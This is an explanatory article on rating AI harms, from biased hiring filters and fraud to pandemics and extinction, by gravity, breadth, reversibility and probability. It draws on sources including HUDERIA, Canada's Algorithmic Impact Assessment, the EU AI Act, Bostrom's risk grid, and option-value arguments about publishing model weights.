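# Rating everyday and catastrophic AI harms by severity, breadth, probability and reversibility

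## Rating unlike AI harms on the same axes

Risk assessment for artificial intelligence (AI) means identifying how AI systems could harm people, judging how serious and how likely each harm is, and deciding which to deal with first. These harms differ greatly. Everyday harms already occur often and are limited in each instance. For example, a hiring program marks down applicants from one ethnic group, a fraudster clones a relative's voice, or a chatbot leaks somebody's medical history. Catastrophic harms exceed a very high threshold, such as a million deaths. The most severe harm is existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or another permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects.

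Anyone with a budget has to compare unlike AI harms. A regulator with forty inspectors cannot assign all forty both to audit hiring software and to check whether a new model could help someone make a pathogen. A developer may have one safety team, and a foundation has a fixed sum to give away. How they divide their resources implies a ranking of harms, even if nobody has written it down.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks on a single five-level severity scale. The risks ranged from discrimination, loss of privacy and fraud to AI-enabled weapons and AI systems that pursue goals nobody intended. The experts answered anonymously, read one another's reasons and could then revise their ratings, a procedure known as the Delphi method. The researchers compared such different risks because risk managers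 have limited resources and have to choose among them. They note that deepfake fraud and discriminatory outputs already harm people daily, whereas forecasters in a tournament they cite put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%.

The same problem can arise inside one firm. An AI system may present some risks that are unlikely but very severe and others that are very likely but less severe. In its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, the OECD (2026), an intergovernmental organisation of mostly high-income countries, expects the firm to show that it is monitoring both and can respond to whichever it considers most significant at the time. This leaves much to the firm's judgement, although the OECD says that judgement should be based on how likely and how severe each harm is.

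### Harm, hazard, risk and severity

Harm is damage done to someone or something. In its work on AI incidents, the OECD counts injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of human rights and of certain legal duties, and damage to property, communities or the environment. A hazard is a source of possible harm, and risk is possible harm considered with its probability. If a language model can give working instructions for growing a dangerous virus, the model is a hazard, deaths in an outbreak would be the harm, and the risk is the combination of those possible deaths and their probability.

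The European Union's AI Act and most everyday speech reserve "risk" for bad outcomes, while the US National Institute of Standards and Technology also counts good ones. A more important difference is whose loss counts. A company can read "risk" as whatever might go wrong for the company. The United Nations' *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (2012), a guide for businesses, defines human-rights risks as those a firm's operations pose to other people, and separates them from risks to the firm itself. The distinction matters for hiring software in particular, because a biased filter that nobody detects may do its owner no harm, yet it harms the rejected applicants as much as one that ends in a lawsuit. The ratings that follow concern harm to the people affected.

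Severity is how bad a harm would be overall if it happened. It doesn't depend on probability, so human extinction is equally severe whether its chance is one in a million or one in ten. Severity has three parts, which together with probability make up the four axes.

| Axis | Question | Usual name in human-rights documents | An example from the OECD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity | How bad is the harm for one person affected? | Scale | An AI system determines the length of criminal sentences |
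| Breadth | How many people, or how much of society, does it reach? | Scope, often including duration | Biased recommendations in a welfare service end financial aid for thousands of families |
| Reversibility | How far, and at what effort, can those affected return to their earlier situation or an equivalent one? | Reversibility, remediability or its opposite, irremediable character | A chatbot recommends self-harm to a user |
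| Probability | How likely is the harm? | Probability or likelihood | A fifth of a chatbot's users report that it shares violent content |

The axes come from two traditions. Safety engineers use severity and probability. The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), a standard for military equipment first issued in 1969, defines risk as a combination of the severity of a mishap and the probability that it will occur, and engineers look up each combination in a table called a risk matrix. Human-rights assessors give probability a smaller role and divide severity into gravity, breadth and reversibility, as set out in guidance on the principles for business that the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. Engineers generally treat a severe mishap as less urgent the less likely it is, whereas the United Nations holds that low probability alone cannot justify giving a severe harm lower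 priority. Recent guidance on AI from the OECD includes all four axes, as does the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026), a non-binding method for assessing what AI systems do to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Neither organisation prescribes a formula for combining them.

The word "scale" is ambiguous here. In the human-rights documents it means gravity, or how serious the harm is for those who suffer it. In ordinary English, a large-scale harm is one that reaches many people, which the same documents call scope. A chatbot that talks one person into suicide has therefore done harm of great scale in the first sense and very small scale in the second. Even specialists use both senses. The United Nations guide has a passage on violations "taking place on a large scale", in the ordinary sense, and Saeri and colleagues write of "civilization-scale" harms, referring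 to how much of society the harm reaches. From here on, "gravity" means how bad a harm is for one person, "breadth" means its reach, and "scale" means only a set of levels or units, as in "severity scale".

### Levels and units

People rate harms on two kinds of scale, and many of the problems with risk ratings come from treating one kind as if it were the other. A scale with units counts something, such as dollars, deaths or chances in a thousand. Four million dollars is twice two million, and the step from two million to three million is as large as the step from eight million to nine million. An ordinal scale gives only an order, so if an assessor calls one harm "critical" and another "marginal", a reader learns that the first is worse but not how much worse.

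The Department of Defense's severity categories are a convenient example because they attach dollar amounts to an ordinal scale. These amounts are anchors, which are examples or numbers that fix what a level means. In the 2012 text, a mishap is Negligible (category 4) if it costs less than $100,000, Marginal (category 3) if it costs at least $100,000, Critical (category 2) if it costs at least $1 million, and Catastrophic (category 1) if it costs at least $10 million. Other anchors cover injury and environmental damage, and a single death is enough for the top category.

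Suppose one mishap costs $50,000 and another costs $20 million. Their categories are 4 and 1, which average 2.5, on the border between Marginal and Critical. That border is $1 million. But the losses average a little over $10 million, which is Catastrophic, and someone who knows only the categories can't tell that. The two results differ by a factor of ten because averaging the category numbers treats the steps between categories as equal, when each boundary is ten times the one below it.

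Many severity scales do not rise by a constant multiple from one level to the next. For physical harm, Saeri and colleagues anchored "substantial" at 1 to 99 casualties, "severe" at up to 1 million deaths and "catastrophic" at more than 1 million. Measured from the bottom of each level, the first step is about a hundredfold and the second about ten-thousandfold. They then report a mean level for each risk, and the two highest means are both 3.49 out of 5, which does not correspond to any number of deaths. The numbers assigned to the levels can also affect which risk has the higher mean. For example, a risk that half the experts rate 1 and half rate 5 has the same mean as a risk that all of them rate 3. If the top level were numbered 10 instead of 5, the levels would stay in the same order, but the first risk's mean would rise to 5.5 while the second's stayed at 3.

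This calls for caution with the averages but hardly justifies discarding the study. Saeri and colleagues concede that the anchors at a given level may not be equivalent across kinds of harm, but argue that they needed a common rubric to get any ratings. They also report the probability that the experts gave to the catastrophic level alone, a figure that does not depend on the distances between levels.

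The names of severity levels, like the numbers, mean different things in different documents. "Catastrophic" begins at one death or $10 million for the Department of Defense, and at more than 1 million deaths or more than $100 billion for Saeri and colleagues. Both thresholds are sensible for their purpose, since an engineer designing a vehicle and a panel surveying all of AI need to sort different harms. But a reader who applies one document's definition to the other will be off by a factor of a million in deaths, so any claim about catastrophic harm needs a stated threshold.

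### Four invented cases

Rating methods are easier to judge when we apply them all to the same cases. The four cases below are invented, and their figures are round numbers that make the arithmetic easy. The figures are not estimates or evidence of how large or how likely these harms are.

| Case | Harm to each person | People directly harmed | Total | Probability in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
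| A. A biased hiring filter wrongly rejects applicants | $2,000 | 20,000 a year | $40 million a year | Almost certain |
| B. Criminals use AI to defraud people | $10,000 | 300,000 a year | $3 billion a year | Almost certain |
| C. A pandemic begins with the help of AI | Death | 5 million | 5 million deaths | 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000 |
| D. Humanity becomes extinct | Death | 8 billion | 8 billion deaths | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

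A and B are easy to compare because both are nearly certain and both are measured in dollars. The fraud is 75 times as large. C and D are both measured in deaths. Extinction would kill 1,600 times as many people as the pandemic and is a tenth as likely. The two pairs share no unit, so to compare $3 billion of fraud with a one-in-a-thousand chance of 5 million deaths, an assessor needs either an exchange rate between money and lives or a way of comparing without one. Some philosophers regard such harms as incommensurable, meaning that no common unit measures both, but this leaves open whether one can be worse than the other.

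The cases also rank differently on different axes. From least to most broad, the order is A, B, C, D. The order for gravity is nearly the same, except that C and D tie because each person affected dies. A and B are the most probable, and D is the least. An assessor will therefore start with extinction if they look only at severity, but with the fraud or the filter if they look only at what is bound to happen this year.

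An ordinal scale built for another purpose can hide all of this. If an assessor stretches the Department of Defense's categories to cover the four cases and treats each total as one event, all four are Catastrophic. The filter and the fraud each cause more than $10 million in losses, and a single death would be enough to put the pandemic and extinction in that category. If the assessor instead rates each rejected applicant separately, the loss is $2,000 and the category is Negligible. The filter moves from the top of the scale to the bottom only because the assessor changed what counts as one harm.

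The table has no column for reversibility, because no single number expresses it. A court can order the employer in case A to pay its rejected applicants, and a bank can refund at least some of the victims in case B. In case C, the survivors can rebuild their institutions but nobody can restore the dead. Case D leaves no survivors. The totals also omit some harms. The $2,000 in case A covers a financial loss but not the wrong of being turned down for one's ethnicity. The 5 million in case C includes only the dead, not the sick or the bereaved, and the 8 billion in case D includes only people alive now, not those who would have been born later.

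## How bad for each person, and how many people

The biased filter in case A does $40 million of damage a year because it costs each of 20,000 applicants $2,000. The total would be the same if forty people lost $1 million each or 40 million people lost a dollar each, but these losses call for different responses. The forty people may lose their homes, and a court can hear their claims one by one. A dollar is too little to sue over, and 40 million refunds might cost more to send than they are worth, so a regulator would do better to stop the practice and fine whoever profited. The rejected applicants have each lost enough to want compensation, but few of them can tell that software was the reason, so somebody has to audit the filter before they can claim it.

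An assessor who records only the total loses the information needed to choose between these responses, because the total doesn't reveal how severe the harm was for each person or how many people it affected. An assessor who records severity and breadth separately can still multiply them to get the total, if both have units. Separate ratings also leave open the disputed moral question of whether 40 million lost dollars are as bad as forty ruined households.

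### Bostrom's grid

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted risks by "scope", the size of the group at risk, and "intensity", how badly each individual in the group would fare. Scope could be personal, local or global, and intensity could be endurable or terminal. A stolen car is personal and endurable, while a fatal car crash is personal and terminal. A recession in one country is local and endurable, while a genocide is local and terminal. The thinning of the ozone layer is global and endurable. Bostrom called global and terminal risks existential. They would either annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential.

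Bostrom later made the grid finer. *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk* (Torres, 2015) discusses a 2008 version in which existential risks are "transgenerational", meaning that they affect everyone now alive and every generation that could ever exist. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) reproduces a version with five levels of scope and three of what Bostrom calls "severity". A local harm affects a region or a distinct group, and a global one affects all or much of humanity. In this version, "trans-generational" means only that a harm lasts for many generations, while "pan-generational" covers all or almost all future generations. People barely notice an imperceptible harm. An endurable harm is significant but does not completely ruin their quality of life, and a crushing one kills them or permanently and drastically reduces their quality of life. The four invented cases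 fall roughly as follows.

| Scope | Imperceptible | Endurable | Crushing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | | | |
| Local | | A. Biased filter; B. Fraud | C. Pandemic, for those who die |
| Global | | C. Pandemic, for everyone else | |
| Trans-generational | | | |
| Pan-generational | | | D. Extinction |

The filter and the fraud fall in the same cell, although the fraud harms 15 times as many people and costs each of them five times as much. Almost any harm counts as local if it affects more than one person but not a large part of humanity. The word "local" also fits the fraud badly, since its victims may live in dozens of countries and have nothing else in common.

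The pandemic belongs in two cells, one for deaths and one for disruption. Its 5 million deaths amount to one person in 1,600, so they are crushing but far from global. The disruption reaches nearly everyone, and most people endure it. Bostrom made the same distinction in 2002 about a world war fought with conventional weapons. He classed it as globally endurable, because humanity could eventually recover, but added that it could be terminal for many individuals and for persecuted ethnic groups.

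Bostrom defines intensity by what happens to each individual, but then applies "endurable" and "terminal" to the target population as a whole. The distinction doesn't matter for a stolen car, where the population is one person, but it matters a great deal for some existential risks. Bostrom includes futures in which human life continues but humanity's potential is permanently thwarted, and people in them might lead tolerable lives. An assessor who uses the grid therefore has to state whether the gravity rating describes individuals or humanity.

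Extinction belongs in the far corner of the grid only if the people who would otherwise have been born count as affected. An assessor who thinks that nobody is harmed by never existing would count only the 8 billion people alive now and place case D two rows higher, at global and crushing. The 2002 grid did not require this choice because its top level of scope already included humankind and its successors.

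The grid also omits probability. Bostrom says a reader can add it as a third dimension, and that, other things equal, a risk is more serious if its probability is substantial and can be changed by human action. Without that dimension, the table does not show that the filter's harm is almost certain this year while extinction has a 1 in 10,000 chance. The grid does not show who suffers, either. A filter that wrongly rejects 20,000 applicants at random belongs in the same cell as one that rejects 20,000 from a single ethnic group.

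Critics have objected to the special status of the corner cell. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, complains that Bostrom set the bar for existential risk "incredibly and unnecessarily high" and so put mass suffering across the planet in a lesser category. This is partly unfair, since Bostrom writes that an endurable risk may still be very serious and isn't acceptable just because it is endurable. But he also writes that the worst disasters in history are, for humankind as a whole, "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life".

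A more practical limitation is that the grid sorts harms without ranking most of them. The corner is worse than every other cell, and a genocide is worse than a recession in the same country. But a genocide is graver than the thinning of the ozone layer and affects fewer people, so the grid doesn't show which deserves more attention. The same is true of most comparisons between a grave harm to few people and a milder harm to many.

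### From Principle 14 to HUDERIA

Human-rights assessors use the same two axes but pay more attention to who is affected. Their definitions go back to Principle 14 of the United Nations *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011). Under that principle, every company must respect human rights, whatever its size, sector or ownership, but the policies and processes it needs depend on its circumstances and the severity of its impacts. According to the commentary, "Severity of impacts will be judged by their scale, scope and irremediable character."

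The test was meant to decide how much a company has to do. Small companies usually have fewer staff and more informal procedures, and the principles allow for that. But the commentary adds that a small company can have severe impacts, and it then needs measures to match them regardless of its size. An example would be a ten-person start-up that sells hiring software to hundreds of firms.

Principle 14 does not define its three terms, but the United Nations guide of 2012 explained them as gravity, breadth and the limits on restoring those affected. Breadth includes people who will be harmed only later, and the guide gives the example of environmental damage with delayed effects. Under the commentary on Principle 18, companies should also pay special attention to groups at heightened risk of vulnerability or marginalisation, and consult the people they may affect.

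The Council of Europe built HUDERIA, its method for AI, on these definitions. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, prepared the original proposal. The Council's Committee of Ministers approved the general methodology in February 2025. In February 2026, it approved the first part of a more detailed model, with lists of questions and examples.

HUDERIA has four elements, which the biased filter can illustrate. The first is a context-based risk analysis, in which a team looks for features of the system and its surroundings that make harm more likely. One of the model's examples is a program that screens applicants for science and technology jobs, learns from past hiring decisions and repeats their discrimination. The team then makes a first estimate of the gravity, breadth, reversibility and probability of each possible impact on each affected group,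 and asks whether anyone should build the system at all or whether existing ways of choosing applicants would work better. If the likely impacts are insignificant, the assessment can end there.

In the second element, assessors consult the people affected and consider how their own background limits what they notice. In the third, they revise their ratings based on what they have learned. In the fourth, they plan how to deal with the harms by, in order of preference, avoiding them, reducing them, restoring the victims or compensating them. For the filter, correcting the software therefore takes precedence over paying the people it rejects. The team repeats the assessment as the system or its surroundings change.

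The questions in the third element make the ratings more precise. To rate gravity, assessors ask who would suffer more from the same harm. Losing $2,000 may lead to eviction for an applicant without savings, but would only annoy one who has them. To rate breadth, they ask which groups are more exposed, how long the effects will last and whether the effects accumulate. The question about accumulation covers systems that operate alongside others with similar functions, systems that reinforce historical disadvantage, and wider cumulative damage, for example to the environment or public health.

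HUDERIA places cumulative effects under breadth, but they can also increase gravity. If several employers buy the same filter, the 20,000 wrongful rejections might fall on 20,000 people once each or on 5,000 people four times each. Counting rejections instead of people would hide the difference. The total loss is $40 million in both cases, but in the second each person loses $8,000 and may be shut out of an entire occupation.

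The Council of Europe also suggests that a method for combining the ratings may consider both grave effects on a few people and slight effects on many when assessing risks to human rights. For democracy and the rule of law, it may consider broad and long-lasting effects on persons, institutions and society. Considering both kinds of effect on human rights keeps an assessor from overlooking a chatbot that drives one user to suicide because few people are affected, or a small unfairness in a system that millions use because each harm is slight. But the advice is optional, and it doesn't specify how many slight harms, if any, would deserve as much attention as one grave harm.

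### Counting people and counting shares

To measure breadth, an assessor first has to decide whom to count. The HUDERIA model illustrates reach with an employment agency that handles about 10,000 applicants a year ("moderate"), a health insurer with 1.2 million policyholders ("large") and a digital identity system for more than 50 million people ("very large"). These figures include everyone the system deals with, most of whom may come to no harm. The 20,000 people in case A are only those wrongly rejected, so the filter's reach in the model's sense would be larger. The model's example of a "small" system is a charity's chatbot for survivors of domestic violence. The figure given, 60, is the number of employees, although the people at risk from bad advice are the survivors.

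The word "affected" is also ambiguous at the top of the scale. Grey and Segerie call AI risks catastrophic when they affect roughly 10% of the world's population, now about 800 million people, and recovery remains possible. If only deaths count, the pandemic in case C falls short of that threshold by a factor of 160. If the sick, the bereaved and the unemployed also count, it might qualify. One of Grey and Segerie's historical examples is the 1918 influenza pandemic, which killed 50 to 100 million people. That was well under 10% of the world's population at the time, so the example fits only if "affected" includes survivors. They also say that catastrophic risks affect "millions to billions of people", and the lower end of that range is far below 800 million.

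A threshold of 10% measures breadth as a share, but the figures in the four cases are counts, which don't show how concentrated a harm is within a group. Suppose the 20,000 rejected applicants all belong to an ethnic group with 50,000 job-seekers, in a country with 20 million. The filter has harmed 0.1% of the country's job-seekers and 40% of the group's. When a harm is this concentrated, others in the group may stop applying, and relatives who would have supported one another may all be out of work at once.

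HUDERIA allows for it by considering what the Council of Europe calls the level of exposure, the proportion of a group that an AI system adversely affects. For example, poorer people may be highly exposed to a system that allocates public benefits, even if they are a small part of the population. In a related way, the United Nations guide lets a grave and systematic violation of human rights count as "gross" because of its large scale or because it targets particular groups, so a violation against a small group can qualify without large numbers of victims. Such allowances matter in Bostrom's example of genocide, because a count of persons alone would rank the destruction of a people with 10,000 members below the biased filter.

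Shares also have a weakness, because they depend on the choice of group. Five million deaths are 0.06% of humanity but could be the entire population of a small country. In a very small group, a few cases can produce an alarming percentage. If a filter wrongly rejects four of the five applicants from a tiny minority, exposure is 80% and there are four victims. An assessor who chooses the group after seeing the results can make almost any harm look broad or narrow. It is safer to report both the count and the share, and to choose the groups in advance.

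### Harm to institutions

Some harms have no obvious victims to count. Suppose 40 million voters each see a few fabricated news stories before an election. The effect on any one voter may be too small to notice, and nobody can show who would have voted differently without the stories. Yet the stories may have changed the result, or convinced the losing side that no result can be trusted. Grey and Segerie include the failure of democratic institutions under sustained AI-powered disinformation among their catastrophic risks, because people who no longer share a picture of reality cannot make decisions together.

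An assessor could count the voters who believed the stories, but their number is unknown. Counting every citizen makes the breadth enormous but leaves the gravity for each person close to zero, unless losing a fair election is itself a harm to each citizen. Human-rights definitions offer limited help. The United Nations guide defines an adverse impact as the removal or reduction of an individual's ability to enjoy human rights. The UN Guiding Principles warn companies against weakening the integrity of judicial processes, but the three criteria of severity, as the guide explains them, cover effects on people, not courts. HUDERIA considers democracy and the rule of law separately, but it still defines breadth by the number of people affected and reversibility by what can be restored to them.

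One way round this is to treat the institution as the thing harmed. An assessor would then describe which function it has lost, for how long, and how many people depend on that function, as in "For two years, courts serving 10 million people could not tell fabricated recordings from real ones." The lost function replaces gravity, and the 10 million people are the breadth. This description is specific enough for two assessors to identify where they disagree, though it does not turn the harm into a quantity comparable with deaths or dollars.

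Assessors can also easily miss institutional harm when they examine one system at a time. Ten recommendation programs may each have a negligible effect on an election but a large effect together. HUDERIA's question about systems that operate alongside others is therefore especially important, although a company assessing its own product may know little about the other nine.

### Counting breadth twice

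Separate axes work only if each measures something different. Many severity scales define their levels partly by the number of victims. Saeri and colleagues, for example, reserve "catastrophic" for more than 1 million deaths. This is reasonable for a scale of overall severity, but an assessor who treats the level as a measure of how bad the harm is for each person, and then adds a rating for breadth, mistakenly counts the number of victims twice.

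An assessor who enters the total loss as the gravity and then multiplies by the number of victims counts the victims twice. The fraud in case B costs each of its 300,000 victims $10,000, for a total of $3 billion. Multiplying that total by 300,000 again gives $900 trillion, several times what the world economy produces in a year. The same mistake turns the filter's $40 million into $800 billion. The fraud's harm then appears to be 1,125 times as large as the filter's instead of 75 times, because the ratio between their numbers of victims, 15, is counted twice.

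Counting the number of people under both gravity and breadth can reverse a ranking, and the mistake is easy to miss on an ordinal scale because it produces no absurd figure. Suppose an assessor rates gravity and breadth from 1 to 5 and adds the two, which is a crude way to combine them. A chatbot that talks one person into suicide gets 5 for gravity and 1 for breadth, for a total of 6. The biased filter gets 2 and 3, for a total of 5. Now suppose that the gravity levels include numbers of people, so that level 5 requires a million deaths and a single death is level 3. The suicide's total falls to 4 while the filter's is still at least 5, so the filter now ranks higher although neither harm has changed. This kind of double counting favours broad harms and penalises grave harms to few people, which separate axes are meant to keep from being ranked too low.

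The remedy is to describe every gravity level by what happens to one person, such as "loses a month's income" or "dies", and to leave the number of people affected to the breadth scale. If a published scale already combines gravity and breadth, an assessor can use it to rate overall severity and skip the separate breadth rating.

Vulnerability and duration can also be counted twice. HUDERIA mentions vulnerability under both gravity and breadth, which is defensible because whether poorer applicants suffer more from a rejection is a separate question from whether the filter rejects a larger share of them. An assessor who has evidence for only one of these but raises both ratings because the applicants are poor has counted one fact twice. HUDERIA puts duration under breadth, but a harm that lasts for years is also worse for each person who suffers it, and Bostrom's "crushing" level includes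 permanent losses as well as death. A team that rates gravity, breadth and reversibility therefore has to decide beforehand which one of the three ratings will account for an injury being permanent.

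## Whether the harm can be undone

People call a harm irreversible in at least four situations: when nobody can restore what was lost, when restoring it is possible but expensive, when money can make up for the loss but nobody can restore it, and when the harm is reversible now but soon won't be. HUDERIA defines reversibility by how far, and with how much effort, people can return to their earlier situation or an equivalent one. That definition covers all four situations, so two assessors can both follow it and still mean different things by the same rating.

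### Four meanings of "irreversible"

Death is the clearest example of a harm that nobody can physically undo. Some losses of privacy cannot be undone either. If a chatbot reveals a patient's medical history to her colleagues, the operator can delete the message, but the colleagues will still know what it said.

Other harms are irreversible only in the sense that undoing them costs more than anyone will pay. If attackers use AI to wipe a city's land registry, clerks may be able to rebuild it from paper deeds and old tax records over several years. An assessor who calls this damage irreversible is predicting that no one will fund the work. The time and money needed also depend on who is trying to undo the harm. A bank can correct a false entry in a credit record in minutes, while the customer may need a lawyer and a year of letters to get the bank to do it.

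Compensation does not always undo a harm. A court can award a surgeon who loses a hand all the income she would have earned, but it cannot restore the hand. The phrase "or an equivalent one" in HUDERIA's definition leaves room for such payments, which make up for lost wages much better than for lost limbs. When somebody dies, the payment goes to the relatives rather than to the person who was harmed most.

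Finally, some harms can be undone only for a limited time. A recount can correct a rigged election before the winner takes office, but a later correction is much harder if the winner has already replaced the judges. A developer can keep a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) on its own servers indefinitely, but once it publishes them, it can't recall the copies other people may have made. In such cases an assessor should record the deadline, because a rating of "reversible" is misleading if it will soon stop being true.

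What a regulator should do depends on whether, and for how long, a harm can be undone. An insurance fund can pay for costly repairs and compensation, but only prevention could have helped people who have died. Where a harm can be reversed only for a limited time, the most useful spending may be on detecting it early.

How long a harm lasts is separate from whether it can be undone, although many scales merge the two. A week of severe pain ends by itself but can't be undone, whereas a false credit record may last ten years and take a minute to delete. *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (Khan and Prithula, 2025) treats reversibility and duration as two attributes of a harm that both affect how serious it is ethically.

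Whether a harm can be undone also depends on whose position the assessor considers. A wrongful death is irreversible for the victim, and her family may never recover from it, but her society does. Even the Black Death, which killed between a quarter and a half of Europeans, did not permanently reduce Europe's population. Saeri and colleagues call economic harm catastrophic once it reaches $100 billion, but that is less than 0.1% of what the world produces in a year, and governments could compensate for it if they chose to. Their scale may therefore rate a reversible loss "catastrophic" and a single death, which is irreversible, only "substantial".

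An economy may recover from a crash within five years, but too late for pensioners who lost their savings and died in the meantime. Khan and Prithula list kinds of entity that can be harmed, including living individuals, marginalised groups, public institutions, ecosystems and democratic norms. An assessor could rate reversibility separately for each affected entity, because an average would hide the people who never recover.

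### How Canada and the European Union grade it

Canada has made reversibility part of an administrative rule. Before a federal department uses software to make or assist decisions about people, it must complete a questionnaire that places the system at one of four impact levels, each with its own duties. The May 2026 edition of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and the percentage of those points scored determines the level.

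The table combines those percentages with the descriptions and duties in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, as it stood from April 2023 until the June 2025 amendment.

| Level | Percentage of maximum score, 2026 | Typical impacts, 2023 text | Final decision, 2023 text | Special approval, 2023 text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25 | Reversible and brief | Software may decide | None |
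| II | 26–50 | Likely reversible and short-term | Software may decide | None |
| III | 51–75 | Difficult to reverse and ongoing | A human must decide | Deputy head of the department |
| IV | 76–100 | Irreversible and perpetual | A human must decide | Treasury Board |

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Progress on AI in government* says the 2025 amendment strengthened senior accountability and added more detailed questions about impacts. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a consultation draft, proposed that an assistant deputy minister approve systems even at Levels I and II. It kept reversibility and duration in the proposed descriptions of the levels, but added the sensitivity of the data and the circumstances of the people affected. The Secretariat used to tell departments that reversibility and expected duration distinguished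 the levels. Its current guidance similarly mentions them alongside the system's context and the risk from its data. Higher levels still bring stricter peer review and more human involvement.

Reversibility counts for less in the score than the descriptions suggest. In *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* (2023), Canada's immigration department (IRCC) assessed two rule-based tools that sort work permit applications and confirm eligibility in routine cases. The department answered that the impacts were reversible, which added 1 point, and that some might last longer than a few months, which added 2. The tools' connections to other computer systems added 4 points, more than reversibility and duration combined. The total was 52 points, or Level II.

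Under the current scoring, a department also can't tell from a system's level how reversible its impacts are. The 20 questions about impact, which cover rights, health and money as well as reversibility, are worth at most 52 of the 169 points, or 31%. A system with the worst possible answer to all 20 would reach only Level II if it scored zero elsewhere, though no real system would. The scoring also deducts 15% from the risk score if the department earns at least 80% of the available points for mitigation. A project with 90 points would then fall from Level III to Level II, even if none of its precautions made the impacts easier to reverse.

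IRCC explained its answer by saying that refused applicants have 90 days to re-apply and can ask the Federal Court to review the decision, and that it approves many people whom it once refused. It added that the tools themselves can't refuse anybody. These are good reasons for a low rating, but an applicant who discovers an error after 90 days can no longer re-apply.

Under Article 7 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, the European Commission can add new uses of AI to the list of high-risk ones. One criterion it must consider is how easily people can correct or reverse the system's outcome with the technical means available. Outcomes that harm health, safety or fundamental rights do not count as easily reversible, so a discriminatory job rejection would not qualify even if the employer could hire the applicant the next day. Another criterion is whether existing law provides effective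 redress, excluding claims for damages. Both provisions keep the Commission from treating a harm as minor because the victim can receive compensation afterwards.

Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines the "serious incidents" that providers of high-risk systems must report. They include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of duties that protect fundamental rights. Disruption of critical infrastructure counts only if it is "serious and irreversible", and the provider must then report it within two days instead of the usual fifteen. "Irreversible" is hard to apply to this kind of disruption. A three-day power cut ends when the power returns, so on a literal reading it is reversible, however much harm it did. If it counts as irreversible because nobody can give people back those three days of electricity, then every disruption is irreversible and the word excludes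 nothing.

### The value of waiting

Even if two harms would be equally bad after any possible repairs, there may still be a reason to take more care over the irreversible one. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher gave that reason in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), using the example of a natural area that somebody wants to develop. A planner who preserves the area this year can still develop it next year, knowing more, but developing it now removes that choice. Preservation therefore has an extra value that a comparison of expected benefits leaves out. Claude Henry independently reached a similar result in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* (1974).

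An invented example shows the size of the effect. A developer is deciding whether to publish a model's weights. Publishing them would bring society $10 million of benefits in each of two years. There is a 20% chance that the model is dangerous, in which case it will cause $70 million of damage in the second year if the weights are public by then. Tests at the end of the first year will reveal whether it is dangerous.

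| Choice | Result if harmless (80%) | Result if dangerous (20%) | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish now | +$20 million | −$50 million | +$6 million |
| Never publish | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait a year, then publish only if harmless | +$10 million | 0 | +$8 million |
| Release now in a form that the developer can withdraw | +$20 million | +$10 million | +$18 million |

A developer who considers only the first two rows will publish, since $6 million is better than nothing. Waiting gives up $10 million in the first year but is better still, because it avoids the damage if the tests go badly. The last row isolates the effect of irreversibility. The model, the danger and the possible damage are unchanged, but the developer can switch off access after the tests, for example because the model runs only on the developer's own servers. Being able to withdraw the model is worth $12 million, the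 difference between the last row and the first.

In general, let *b* be the benefit per year, *L* the damage and *p* the chance of danger. The expected value of publishing now is 2*b* − *pL*, and that of waiting is (1 − *p*)*b*. Waiting is better when *p*(*L* − *b*) is greater than *b*, which with the figures above means when the chance of danger exceeds one in six. The now-or-never comparison favours publication until the chance reaches two in seven, so between those two values it favours publication when waiting is better. This does not assume that the developer dislikes risk. Arrow and Fisher stressed that their result holds for a planner who cares only about averages, and Henry showed that planners who replace uncertain benefits with their averages, as if nothing more would be learned, choose the irreversible option too often.

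The argument depends on learning something in time. Without the tests, the developer would know no more in the second year than in the first. Publishing then would have an expected value of −$4 million, so the developer would withhold the model and would have gained nothing by waiting. If the tests have only some chance of giving an answer, waiting is worth that chance multiplied by $8 million, which is better than immediate publication only if the chance exceeds 75%. Arrow and Fisher give little support to a pause without a plan to learn more.

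An irreversible act can cause reversible harm. In the example, the damage is financial and somebody might repay all of it, but the developer can't recall the weights. Option value is therefore a reason for caution in deciding whether to publish, but it doesn't by itself make the resulting harm more severe, so raising the severity rating as well would count it twice.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein turned option value into a rule for regulators in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006). When a harm is irreversible and better information is coming, he argued, regulators should pay to keep their options open, but no more than those options are worth. He gave separate reasons for extra precaution against catastrophic harm: people neglect unlikely disasters, simple estimates miss a disaster's secondary effects, and a margin of safety can be worth buying, much like insurance. The two kinds of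 harm overlap, but the extinction of an obscure beetle is irreversible without being catastrophic, and a catastrophic financial crash can pass within a few years.

Sunstein also noticed that any act is irreversible if described narrowly enough, since even a lost afternoon can't be recovered. The label matters only when the loss is serious and nothing comparable can replace it. *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008) pairs option value with this second idea, that some things have no substitute and a price doesn't capture what is lost when they are destroyed. The second idea applies to a death even when there is nothing further to learn, so it gives irreversibility some weight in the severity rating itself, though it provides no formula for how much.

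### When delay is irreversible too

Delaying the use of an AI system can also harm people. If a model could help doctors diagnose cancer, some patients will die during the year of tests, and those deaths are as permanent as any the model might cause. A careful hiring program might have given interviews to applicants whom prejudiced managers turned away. Sunstein accepts that precautions can impose irreversible losses of their own. An assessor who considers the irreversibility of action but not of inaction has prejudged the question in favor of waiting.

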